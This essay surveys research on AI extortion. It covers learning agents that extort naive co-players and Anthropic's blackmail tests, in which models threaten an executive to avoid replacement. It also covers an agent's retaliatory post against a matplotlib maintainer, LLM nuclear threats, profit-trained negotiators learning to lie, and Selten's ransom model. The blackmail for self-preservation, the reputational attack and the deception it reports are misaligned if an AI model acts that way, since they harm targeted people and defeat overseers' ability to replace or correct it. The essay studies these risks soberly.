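Agents with this objective learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues compare the resulting policies to zero-determinant strategies because both push the learner into cooperating on unequal terms. But a zero-determinant rule holds the same ratio however long play lasts, whereas these agents coaxed naive learners into cooperating early in the series of games and exploited them towards the end. An agent that knows the series is finite has good reason to do this, because the opponent's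 last update can no longer reduce its payoff. A kidnapper who expects no future ransoms has a similar reason to take the money and keep the hostage.

Meulemans and colleagues then took two agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative. This may be because each agent's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate more. For example, two players who both use Alice's rule get 1 point each, but either could get 1.91 by always cooperating instead. As both respond to this incentive, they move together towards mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each.

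Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learned to cooperate with each other without a separate stage of practice on weak opponents when they trained against both naive learners and other shapers. The naive learners gave them an incentive to switch from defection to extortion, and the other shapers gave them one to soften extortion into cooperation. A group made up only of shapers never escaped mutual defection, because no agent in such a group updates between games and so none can observe how its defection changes what another learns.

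The process can stall, as it did with LOLA agents. They cooperated when they predicted only a few of the opponent's learning steps, but when they predicted many, both ended up with low scores, although neither was simply defecting. Meulemans and colleagues fixed one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, and the learner gave in to extortion. Each LOLA agent had in effect been treating the other as a learner that would eventually yield.

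There is less evidence for the last step, from a mixed group to cooperation, than for the first. Meulemans and colleagues observed it both in exact calculations, repeated from 32 random starting points, and with neural networks that learned from sampled games. But Lee and colleagues, who had to rebuild the method without released code, could reproduce only the extortion of naive learners. Their version scored 0.035 on their test of cooperation in a mixed group, for which they had set a pass mark of 0.5. The reconstruction may have failed because of its own errors, so this result does not refute the finding, but it suggests that the cooperative outcome is fragile. By contrast, several teams using different methods have found that shapers take advantage of naive learners.

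### Extorting a model that no longer trains

Companies often deploy a language model with its parameters fixed. Other agents can still shape such a model because it can adapt within a conversation, where each output depends on everything that came before it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that it is enough to make an agent extortable.

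Their agents were sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from the whole history so far. Language models are much larger networks of the same kind. Each agent played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half of them against other learning agents and half against simple opponents with randomly drawn fixed strategies that, like Alice's, depended only on the previous round. The agent had to work out from the play which kind of opponent it faced.

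Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the second, the agent's network learned to predict entire games, including both players' moves and its own rewards. Before each move, the agent simulated how the game might continue and estimated the reward *Q* from each option. It then multiplied each option's original probability by exp(β*Q*), where β sets how strongly the estimate counts, rescaled the results to add up to 1, and used them to choose its move. The network then trained on the games this improved policy produced.

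Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other in experiments repeated with ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. In one variation, agents trained only against another learning agent and never met the random fixed strategies. In the other, they met both kinds of opponent but were told at the start which kind they faced and, if it was a fixed strategy, exactly what that strategy was. Both variations ended in mutual defection. To learn to cooperate, agents seem to need a reason to work out whom they are playing, because this makes them adapt during a game.

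A further set of experiments separated the stages:

1. Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward.
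3. They took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more as a game went on, and training then strengthened the change from game to game until both were cooperative.

The second stage is the most direct evidence on whether training rewards extortion. The new agent had no shaping objective and no access to its opponent's parameters. It maximised its own reward over a long game against an opponent that adapted, and extortion increased that reward. A developer who trains a negotiating agent against a frozen but adaptable model would unintentionally create similar conditions.

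The third stage used simpler training methods, and its results support the account that Meulemans and colleagues gave, but the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. The variation in which agents knew their opponents also raises a practical doubt, because businesses usually know whose agent they are dealing with and may know which model it runs on. If that knowledge removes the need to adapt, agents could end up in mutual defection even where a mixed population would otherwise have led them to cooperate.

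### When only one side has leverage

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma make it more likely that two extortioners will end up cooperating. Each can hurt the other equally by defecting, so neither can win outright, and when both stop defecting, their combined score rises from 2 points per round to 6.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, they lose 100 each. Going straight resembles a real threat more closely than defection does, because carrying out the threat badly hurts the threatener. LOLA learned to go straight, which worked against opponents that gave way. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points, so they crashed in most rounds.

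The order of moves also mattered, as Schelling's account of commitment would suggest. M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87 when it had to start from a random policy, but 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5 when it could choose its opening policy.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a milder version of Chicken, where each driver gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS and Shaper, which had trained only against naive learners, averaged 0.06 and 0.26 points against each other. A naive learner facing either of them got 0.98, mostly by giving way. Agents trained only against targets that yield are badly prepared for one that doesn't. M-FOS and Shaper had no chance to train further against each other. With enough such training they might have learned to swerve, but outside a simulation two threateners may not get thousands of crashes to learn from.

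A different problem arises when only one side can do harm. Alice's button costs her $500 to press and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. Suppose Alice starts out always demanding $1,000 and pressing the button whenever Bob refuses, Bob starts out never paying, and both are naive learners with the same step size. Refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, so the pull on him towards paying has a strength of 9,000. Each refused threat costs Alice $500, so the pull on her towards giving up threats has a strength of 500.

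At the start, training changes Bob's behavior 18 times as fast as the extorter's. Once he pays more than a third of the time, which is her break-even rate, training starts pushing her toward making threats instead of away from it. Training would also push her to stop pressing the button, because pressing it only loses her money, but Bob would be paying every time long before she learned to stop.

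The result depends on how often Alice carries out her threat at the start of training, since Bob has no reason to learn to pay if she does so after fewer than one in ten refusals. A policy that already has some tendency to carry out threats, perhaps from training on human text or against other victims, is therefore much more dangerous than one that has to learn this from scratch.

Nothing in this game pushes Alice and Bob towards a fairer outcome. Bob has no button, so he cannot make Alice's reward depend on treating him well, except by refusing to pay at great cost to himself. A payment moves $1,000 from Bob to Alice and creates no surplus for them to share. Their combined reward is highest when the button is never pressed, whether Bob pays every time or Alice never threatens him. If Bob had a button too, they might end up swapping equal payments, or pressing both buttons and losing $10,500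 each.

Among these experiments, a game by Meulemans and colleagues comes closest to including a separate power to harm. Two players harvest apples and clean a polluted river, and each can "zap" the other, who then freezes for a while and can neither harvest nor clean. Shapers induced naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning, yet the learners still earned higher rewards than they did alongside agents trained with rival methods. But both players could zap, and both gained from a cleaner river. Zapping could have fallen because the players had abandoned force, or because the prospect of being zapped deterred each of them.

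One party can also gain leverage over another by being the only one that can keep learning. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents learned to extort a target whose parameters were frozen, and cooperation appeared once two extortioners could train against each other. A company that can keep training its agent against a rival's released model, when the rival cannot train back, would remain at the extortion stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article raises the related worry that if the best protection against a shaper is a more sophisticated learner, those who can afford the most computing power will be the hardest to extort and the best placed to extort others.

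## Threats by language models in bargaining tests and in use

Outside the matrix games, a language model can make a demand and say what it will do if the demand isn't met. Models have done this in tests, and the attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 comes close to being an example from real use.

Such behaviour has at least three possible sources. A language model is trained to predict human text, which includes many stories about blackmailers and rebellious machines, so it may reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. Its reasoning within a single episode may instead produce a threat as a way to use leverage it has found to reach a goal. Or its training may have rewarded threats and so made them more frequent. Training for profit would teach models to extort only in this last case.

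Researchers can try to tell whether a model's threats come from imitation, reasoning or reward training by changing one thing at a time. Changing the text given to the model should affect imitation, changing its goal or options should affect reasoning, and changing the reward should affect behavior learned through reward training. Results from changing the goal are the hardest to interpret, because a new goal also changes the kind of story the model seems to be in and so may affect imitation too.

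### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played Alex, an assistant instructed to serve American interests that could read the company's email and send messages without approval. Alex could learn from the emails that the company was taking a more global direction and would replace it later that day with a system that had the opposite goals. It could also learn that Kyle Johnson, the executive behind the replacement, was having an affair.

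The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In an earlier run, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to Kyle's wife and superiors and offered terms: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This is extortion in the full sense, with both a threat and a promise to hold back if the target complied. A careful target might have doubted the threat, since Claude could not send the emails after the wipe unless it had scheduled them in advance.

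The main experiment ran each model 100 times. A second version removed the instruction to serve American interests and described the model's replacement as a better-performing system with the same priorities. The table shows how often each of nine models attempted blackmail, as a share of its runs.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
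| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to defend, which would make sense if it had been reasoning about how to serve American interests. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4 less well, because it usually blackmailed Kyle even without an assigned goal. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that allowed blackmail. In a control version where the models faced neither a goal conflict nor replacement, none of the 16 blackmailed anyone.

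The models' written reasoning often looks like deliberation. Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks, and Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" before doing so. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 per cent, but it still made the threat 37 per cent of the time.

Some of the other harmful runs were sabotage rather than extortion, because Kyle could do nothing to stop the model from revealing his affair. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed his wife about it while posing as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company.

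### Whether the scenario was too contrived

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed it had designed the tests to force the models' behaviour by limiting their choices. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to talk Kyle out of the planned shutdown, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would do the same. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. Because the emails placed the affair next to the shutdown, a model might have used it simply because its inclusion suggested that it was meant to be used.

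Anthropic replies that the prompts also worked on other companies' models, for which nobody had tuned them, and that the behaviour did not seem to depend on the model treating the scenario as a test. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4 another 500 times and told it to decide first whether the situation was real. It classified the situation as a test in 64.8 per cent of runs and as real in 21.4 per cent. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it classified as a test and 55.1 per cent of those it classified as real. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail.

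This is good evidence that the models weren't just playing along. But the comparison is between runs that Claude itself sorted, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided. More importantly, a model that believes the scenario can still only blackmail or fail. Real workplaces usually offer other options, and Anthropic found that models preferred ethical ones when they had them.

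The 96 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. The experiment shows that many models of that generation would threaten a person when a threat looked like the only way to avoid failure. The researchers counted only threats, so the experiment cannot show whether threats win concessions.

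### Anthropic's explanation and its fix

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes three possible explanations for Claude's blackmail. Training meant to make the model behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Training for other purposes might have taught the model habits that carried over. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from.

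The researchers concluded that the threats arose largely because almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When given an email account and a crisis, it continued the prompt as though it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude.

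The researchers then trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but this extra training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that imitation matters. It doesn't prove that old stories caused the bad conduct, because new stories might improve conduct whatever the original cause. Anthropic was less careful on social media, where, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, it blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

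The evidence against reward as a cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not been trained on the extra documents. But that experiment used only training tasks meant to make the model harmless. The result counts against the idea that safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but it does not show whether training on other tasks had encouraged it.

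The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. This is encouraging because those conversations were very different from the tests.

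Claude Opus 4.5 and later models were trained with these methods, and Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also close to zero, but it had trained on scenarios like the test and still misbehaved more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers for other failures and found models secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. None of these is blackmail, but a clean score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

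Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning bad behaviour that its training rewards. If a company trained a negotiating agent in a setting where threats raised profits, good stories alone might not stop the agent from learning to threaten.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, the target of the February attack, helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had submitted a change that it said made some code 36 per cent faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's log, describes what it did next under the heading "Counterattack". The agent searched Shambaugh's record, found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him, and published a post accusing him of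 hypocrisy. It then linked to the post from the closed request, commenting "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act online. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said that they had set it up as a social experiment, gave it replies of five to ten words and had not read the post before it went up. The operator also wrote that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not". The operator switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which one wrote the attack.

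Activity records partly support the operator's account. Shambaugh reports on his blog, The Shamblog, that the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. However, nobody has released logs of the operator's messages, and the operator could have sent instructions at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI.

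Even if no one directed the attack, the agent's instructions would have contributed to it. A file describing its personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The most likely explanation is a mixture of imitation and reasoning within the episode. The model was probably playing the defiant character described in the file, with the rejection giving it someone to oppose. There is no public evidence on whether training had rewarded such attacks.

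Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent was trying to get its code accepted and planned in its log to watch whether he "responds or doubles down", but it never offered him a bargain. It harmed him first, called the post a permanent public record and did not say it would take the post down if he gave way. It later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh also had little to concede, because the maintainers decided on reflection that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

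Retaliation can still make later extortion easier. Schelling's threatener carries out small threats so that people will believe larger ones, and a maintainer who has read about this case may hesitate before rejecting the next agent's code. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, so retaliation can harm a target's reputation.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

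Unlike the cases involving Kyle and Shambaugh, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models respond to each other's threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and at the same time chose their actual action, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

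In every game at least one side used nuclear threats or displays of force, and in 95 per cent of games both did. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves whose aftermath Payne could observe, and after 18 per cent of the moves that reached the use of tactical weapons.

Even these figures overstate compliance, because a model counted as de-escalating if it only acted less aggressively. The models had eight ways to make a concession, starting with a minimal one, and never chose one. Payne suggests that training may make models poor at giving in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The set-up may also have contributed, because the models were playing to win, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return, and a leader who concedes in such a game is usually losing.

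Willingness to escalate helped models win, although the best approach depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, Claude won all six of its matches against other models. It mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches because its opponents learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight, while Claude won two of six. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the other details of each scenario. But models in Anthropic's blackmail test also faced a deadline and certain failure, so a model's restraint in calm conditions may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a crisis.

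Gemini tried to appear irrational, a method Ellsberg had described. It referred to its unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns, and once threatened to launch missiles at the enemy's cities unless the enemy stopped all operations. It won only four of its 12 matches against the other models. The few threats that worked mostly came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

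Credible threats could also lead to escalation. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. In the example of Alice's button, Bob has more reason to pay if he believes her threat, but he has no weapon. A target that can hit back may strike first instead.

The models' weights did not change between games, so the experiment does not show what they would learn from reward. The effect of deadlines suggests that the models reasoned during the game, but their fluent use of Cold War ideas could equally come from the strategic literature in their training text. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though he cannot check this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, reward during training can suppress threats as well as encourage them.

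### Negotiation and training for profit

Most commercial bargaining is about prices, where the word "threat" must be used carefully. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat only if the sender says it will worsen the other side's position unless the other side changes course. An aggressive tone or a reminder that talks may fail isn't enough. The paper's example is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." By the baseline test, this demand may just be hard bargaining.

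*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a similar rule but gives an example closer to extortion. One agent threatens to take all of a resource, so that both get nothing, unless the other agent leaves it alone. Carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener too, just as pressing the button hurts Alice.

Aggression seems to bring limited gains. In a large competition between negotiating agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was crucial to success. Dominant agents claimed more value, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. A designer who cares only about an agent's share of each deal would still have some reason to make it forceful. However, an agent can be dominant without threatening anyone.

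The closest evidence on feigned emotions such as desperation comes from *EvoEmo* (2025), which used an evolutionary search to find the emotional strategies that earned agents the best payoff in price negotiations. The search favoured sellers that used psychological pressure and mild deception. The researchers attribute this to the goal they set, which rewarded a good price and hardly penalised agents for how they got it. They also describe such tactics as a local optimum, a solution that beats similar ones but not necessarily every alternative. Honest cooperation might have done as well, but the search found manipulation more easily.

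Two 2026 studies that used reinforcement learning bear most directly on whether reward teaches such tactics. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for the economic value of its deals. The model passed through four phases, from naive bargaining to what they call "sophisticated linguistic persuasion", and eventually extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger models did. It also held its ground against hostile opponents. An agent trained for profit might therefore become harder to bully, although resisting a rude negotiator is easier than refusing someone who can do real damage.

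*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) examined honesty in bargaining where one side knows more than the other. Training a smaller model to maximise its own gains made it a stronger but less honest negotiator, whether it played the informed or the uninformed side. The researchers did not reward deception, and they penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When they trained both sides together, the agents settled into a one-sided pattern that destroyed part of the value they could have shared. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for profit can teach it a harmful tactic that nobody asked for, although the tactic in this study was lying rather than making threats.

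No study seems to have produced explicit extortion by training a language model for profit. This may be due to the design of the experiments rather than the models. In an ordinary price negotiation, each side's only sanction is to walk away, which leaves the other no worse off than before. Training can reward a bluff about a car's condition or a buyer's budget, but it cannot reward a threat of separate harm if the agent has no way to cause any.

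A direct test would give negotiating agents some real leverage, such as access to the other side's private files, and reward them in training for the value of their deals. Researchers could then vary how often opponents give in and count the threats as training proceeds. The models of 2025 could already write a blackmail note when a situation seemed to call for one, so reinforcement learning would only have to make such notes more frequent. By the arithmetic of Alice's button, it would do so once enough targets gave in.

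## When kidnapping pays: Selten's model of the ransom demand

Whether targets give in depends partly on how much the threatener demands. A small demand brings in less than the target would have paid, and a very large one may bring in nothing. In *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, Selten (1976) worked out which demand is most profitable and when kidnapping is profitable at all. In his model, better policing makes kidnapping less attractive but raises the ransoms kidnappers demand.

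### The moves

The players are a kidnapper and the hostage's family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, set out the game in this order:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to abduct someone. If he doesn't, neither side gains or loses anything.
2. If he does, he demands a ransom *D*.
3. The family offers an amount *C*, anywhere from zero to *D*.
4. With probability *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), the kidnapper kills the hostage in anger, against his own interest.
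5. If he stays calm, he chooses between taking *C* and releasing the hostage, or killing the hostage deliberately.
6. The police catch him with probability *q*, whatever he did.

The family loses *W* if the hostage dies. If the family pays and the kidnapper escapes, it loses the ransom, *C*. If the police catch the kidnapper after he releases the hostage, the family gets the ransom back and he suffers a loss *X*, such as a prison sentence. If he kills the hostage, he loses *Y* if he escapes and *Z* if the police catch him, where *Z* is at least as large as *X*. The model expresses all these losses in money, including the loss of a life.

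The fourth move deals with the problem Alice had with her button. A family facing a perfectly rational kidnapper could offer him next to nothing and expect him to accept. Selten therefore added some irrationality in the form of a constant *a*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the kidnapper kills in anger if the family offers nothing. The danger shrinks as the offer approaches the demand. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, point out that if *a* is zero, the best demand is zero too. The kidnapper's profit therefore depends on the risk that he will kill in anger, even though he would lose money by doing so.

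Threateners sometimes carry out threats without benefiting. The Red Brigades, an Italian far-left group, kidnapped the politician Aldo Moro in March 1978 and killed him after 55 days. In hindsight, the killing had not improved the group's position, so *A cliometric analysis of the Aldo Moro kidnapping and assassination* (Crettez and Deloche, 2009) used Selten's model to look for an explanation.

### The best demand

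We can solve the game by starting near the end. A calm kidnapper expects (1 − *q*)*C* − *qX* from releasing the hostage and −(1 − *q*)*Y* − *qZ* from killing. The first amount is always larger, since killing brings in no money and doesn't lighten the punishment. He will therefore release the hostage, so the family only has to worry that he will lose his temper and kill.

Suppose the family is about to pay in full and considers offering one dollar less. This saves them 1 − *q* dollars on average, because they would have recovered the dollar anyway if the police caught the kidnapper. But it also raises the chance of a killing by *a*/*D*, and a killing would cost them *W* instead of the (1 − *q*)*D* they expect to pay. They do best to pay in full as long as

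(*a*/*D*) × [*W* − (1 − *q*)*D*] ≥ 1 − *q*.

Rearranging this gives the largest demand that the family will meet in full:

*D*\* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × *W*/(1 − *q*).

The kidnapper gains by raising his demand up to *D*\*. Above that, the family offers less as he asks for more, and the hostage is in more danger. If *a* = 0.5, *W* = 9 and *q* = 0.2, where each unit of money is, say, $100,000, then *D*\* is 3.75. If the kidnapper asked for 7.5 instead, the family's best offer would be 1.875, and he would kill the hostage with a probability of 37.5 per cent. If he asked for more than 11.25, they would offer nothing.

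At the best demand, the kidnapper collects (1 − *q*)*D*\* on average, which equals *aW*/(1 + *a*). His expected punishment is *qX*. Kidnapping therefore pays if

*aW*/(1 + *a*) > *qX*.

### Why better policing raises ransoms

The table compares two levels of policing, still with *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 9.

| Chance of capture, *q* | Best demand, *D*\* | Average ransom kept, (1 − *q*)*D*\* | Kidnapping pays if *X* is below |
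|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 7.5 |

When the police catch more kidnappers, families recover more ransoms, so they are willing to pay more up front. The kidnapper raises his demand just enough to keep their average loss, and his average income, at 3. Only his expected punishment changes. If capture would cost him 10, he expects to gain 1 from a kidnapping when the chance of capture, *q*, is 0.2. When *q* is 0.4, he expects to lose 1, so he doesn't kidnap anyone. A rise in ransoms is therefore poor evidence that policing has failed, because ransom figures don't include the kidnappings it deterred.

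This result depends on families getting the ransom back when the police catch the kidnapper. Cartwright and colleagues note that without that repayment, *q* drops out of the formula for the demand, which in the example becomes 3 at either level of policing. If the kidnapper still loses the ransom when he is caught, the limits on *X* fall to 12 and 4.5. Better policing then deters kidnapping without raising the demand.

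The chance of capture can be very low in practice. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examines kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. For each case, it calculates the share of the previous five that had led to an arrest and conviction, and the average was about 6 per cent. If *q* is 0.06, Selten's condition implies that kidnapping pays unless the kidnapper's loss from capture would be nearly 16 times the ransom.

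### When killing the hostage changes the odds

Police may search harder for a killer than for a kidnapper who released the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues therefore split *q* into *q*₀, the chance of capture after a release, and *q*₁, the chance after a killing. They also split the family's loss into *W*₁ if the killer stays free and *W*₂ if the police catch him. The best demand becomes

*D*\* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [(1 − *q*₁)*W*₁ + *q*₁*W*₂]/(1 − *q*₀).

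Suppose *a* is 0.5 again, *W*₁ is 9, *W*₂ is 6 and *q*₀ is 0.2. Raising *q*₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the demand from 3.5 to 3, because the family has slightly less to fear from the worst outcome. Kidnapping then pays only if *X* is below 12, down from 14.

Iqbal and colleagues conclude that police with limited resources should concentrate on raising *q*₁, which reduces both kidnapping and ransoms. Their formula only weakly supports this advice. A calm kidnapper who gets his full demand always releases the hostage, so his chance of capture is *q*₀. Raising *q*₁ affects him only through the comfort the family would take from seeing a killer caught, and it has no effect if *W*₁ and *W*₂ are equal. In the example, with *q*₁ already at 0.6, raising *q*₀ from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the limit on *X* from 12 to 6, though it also raises the demand from 3 to 4.

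They have a better argument for keeping *q*₁ above *q*₀. A calm kidnapper might prefer to kill a hostage if releasing one made capture much more likely than killing did, perhaps because freed hostages can lead the police to their captors. A family that foresaw this would have no reason to pay.

Evidence from Italy suggests that kidnappers respond to the gap between the penalties for kidnapping and murder. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. Deaths became more common after the government raised the penalty for kidnapping, which narrowed this gap. The trend reversed when it later raised the penalty for murder. These changes affected the size of the punishment rather than the chance of capture, and other things in Italy changed over the same decades, but the pattern fits the idea that kidnappers are less likely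 to kill when killing would bring a heavier punishment.

### Why some targets refuse

In Selten's solution, every family pays in full and every hostage is released. In Sardinia, families paid in 75 per cent of the 134 cases in which the victim survived, and another 28 victims, about one in six of all victims, died. Real negotiators also avoid agreeing to a demand at once. *Inside the ransom business*, published in The Conversation, explains that a quick and generous payment attracts more kidnappers to the same family or firm. Selten's family doesn't face this risk because the game ends after one kidnapping.

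Selten's kidnapper also knows exactly how much the family stands to lose. Cartwright and colleagues considered a ransomware attacker who cannot tell victims with a lot to lose from victims with little. Suppose some victims would lose 9 and the rest 2, with *a* at 0.5 and no chance of capture. The attacker could demand 2/3 and collect from everyone, or demand 3 and collect only from those who would lose 9. The higher demand brings in more if that group makes up over two ninths of the victims. The most profitable demand can therefore be one that more than three quarters of victims refuse.

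A threatener can thus profit from a low compliance rate. How low depends on costs that Selten left out, such as preparing the kidnapping, to which he gave a value of zero. A simple formula shows their effect. It is an illustration and does not come from Selten or the later papers. Let *c* be the cost of making a threat, *k* the further cost of carrying it out after a refusal, and *r* the share of targets who pay *D*. Ignoring capture, the threatener earns *rD* − (1 − *r*)*k* − *c* per threat on average, so the break-even compliance rate is

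*r* = (*c* + *k*)/(*D* + *k*).

Alice's rate of one third comes from setting *c* to zero, *k* to $500 and *D* to $1,000. In the next table, the demand stays at 10 and the two costs vary.

| Cost of making a threat, *c* | Cost of carrying it out, *k* | Break-even compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 16.75% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1% |

If threats cost almost nothing to make but remain expensive to carry out, the break-even payment rate falls only to about 17 per cent. When both costs are close to zero, one payment in a thousand is enough. Ransomware is closer to this case than kidnapping is, because the attacker has already locked the files and carries out the threat by doing nothing. In *Ransomware attacks as n-person prisoner’s dilemmas*, von Csefalvay similarly argues that kidnappers are in financial trouble if even a few families refuse, whereas ransomware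 attackers can withstand refusals from most victims. Refusing to pay would put ransomware attackers out of business only if nearly every victim did it.

### From kidnapper to software agent

Most quantities in these formulas have a counterpart when the threatener is an AI agent.

| Quantity | Kidnapper | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The family's loss if the hostage dies | The target's loss of data, a service or a secret |
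| *a* | His temper | The agent's tendency to carry out a threat, whether programmed or learned |
| *q* | Chance that the police catch him | Chance that investigators trace the threat to the agent or its operator |
| *X* | Prison | Punishment of the operator, or shutdown or lost reward for the agent |
| *c* | Planning, a hideout and guards | Computing time, including failed attempts |
| *k* | The act of killing and a harsher sentence | Often almost nothing, such as leaving files locked or sending an email |

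A good backup brings *W* close to zero however capable the attacker is, so an agent does not necessarily gain a larger *W*. The target's means also limit the ransom. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) puts the most an attacker can get at the lower of the data's value and the amount the victim can afford. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) agreed that payments by small and medium-sized firms depend more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. They expected help from AI to increase ransoms only modestly.

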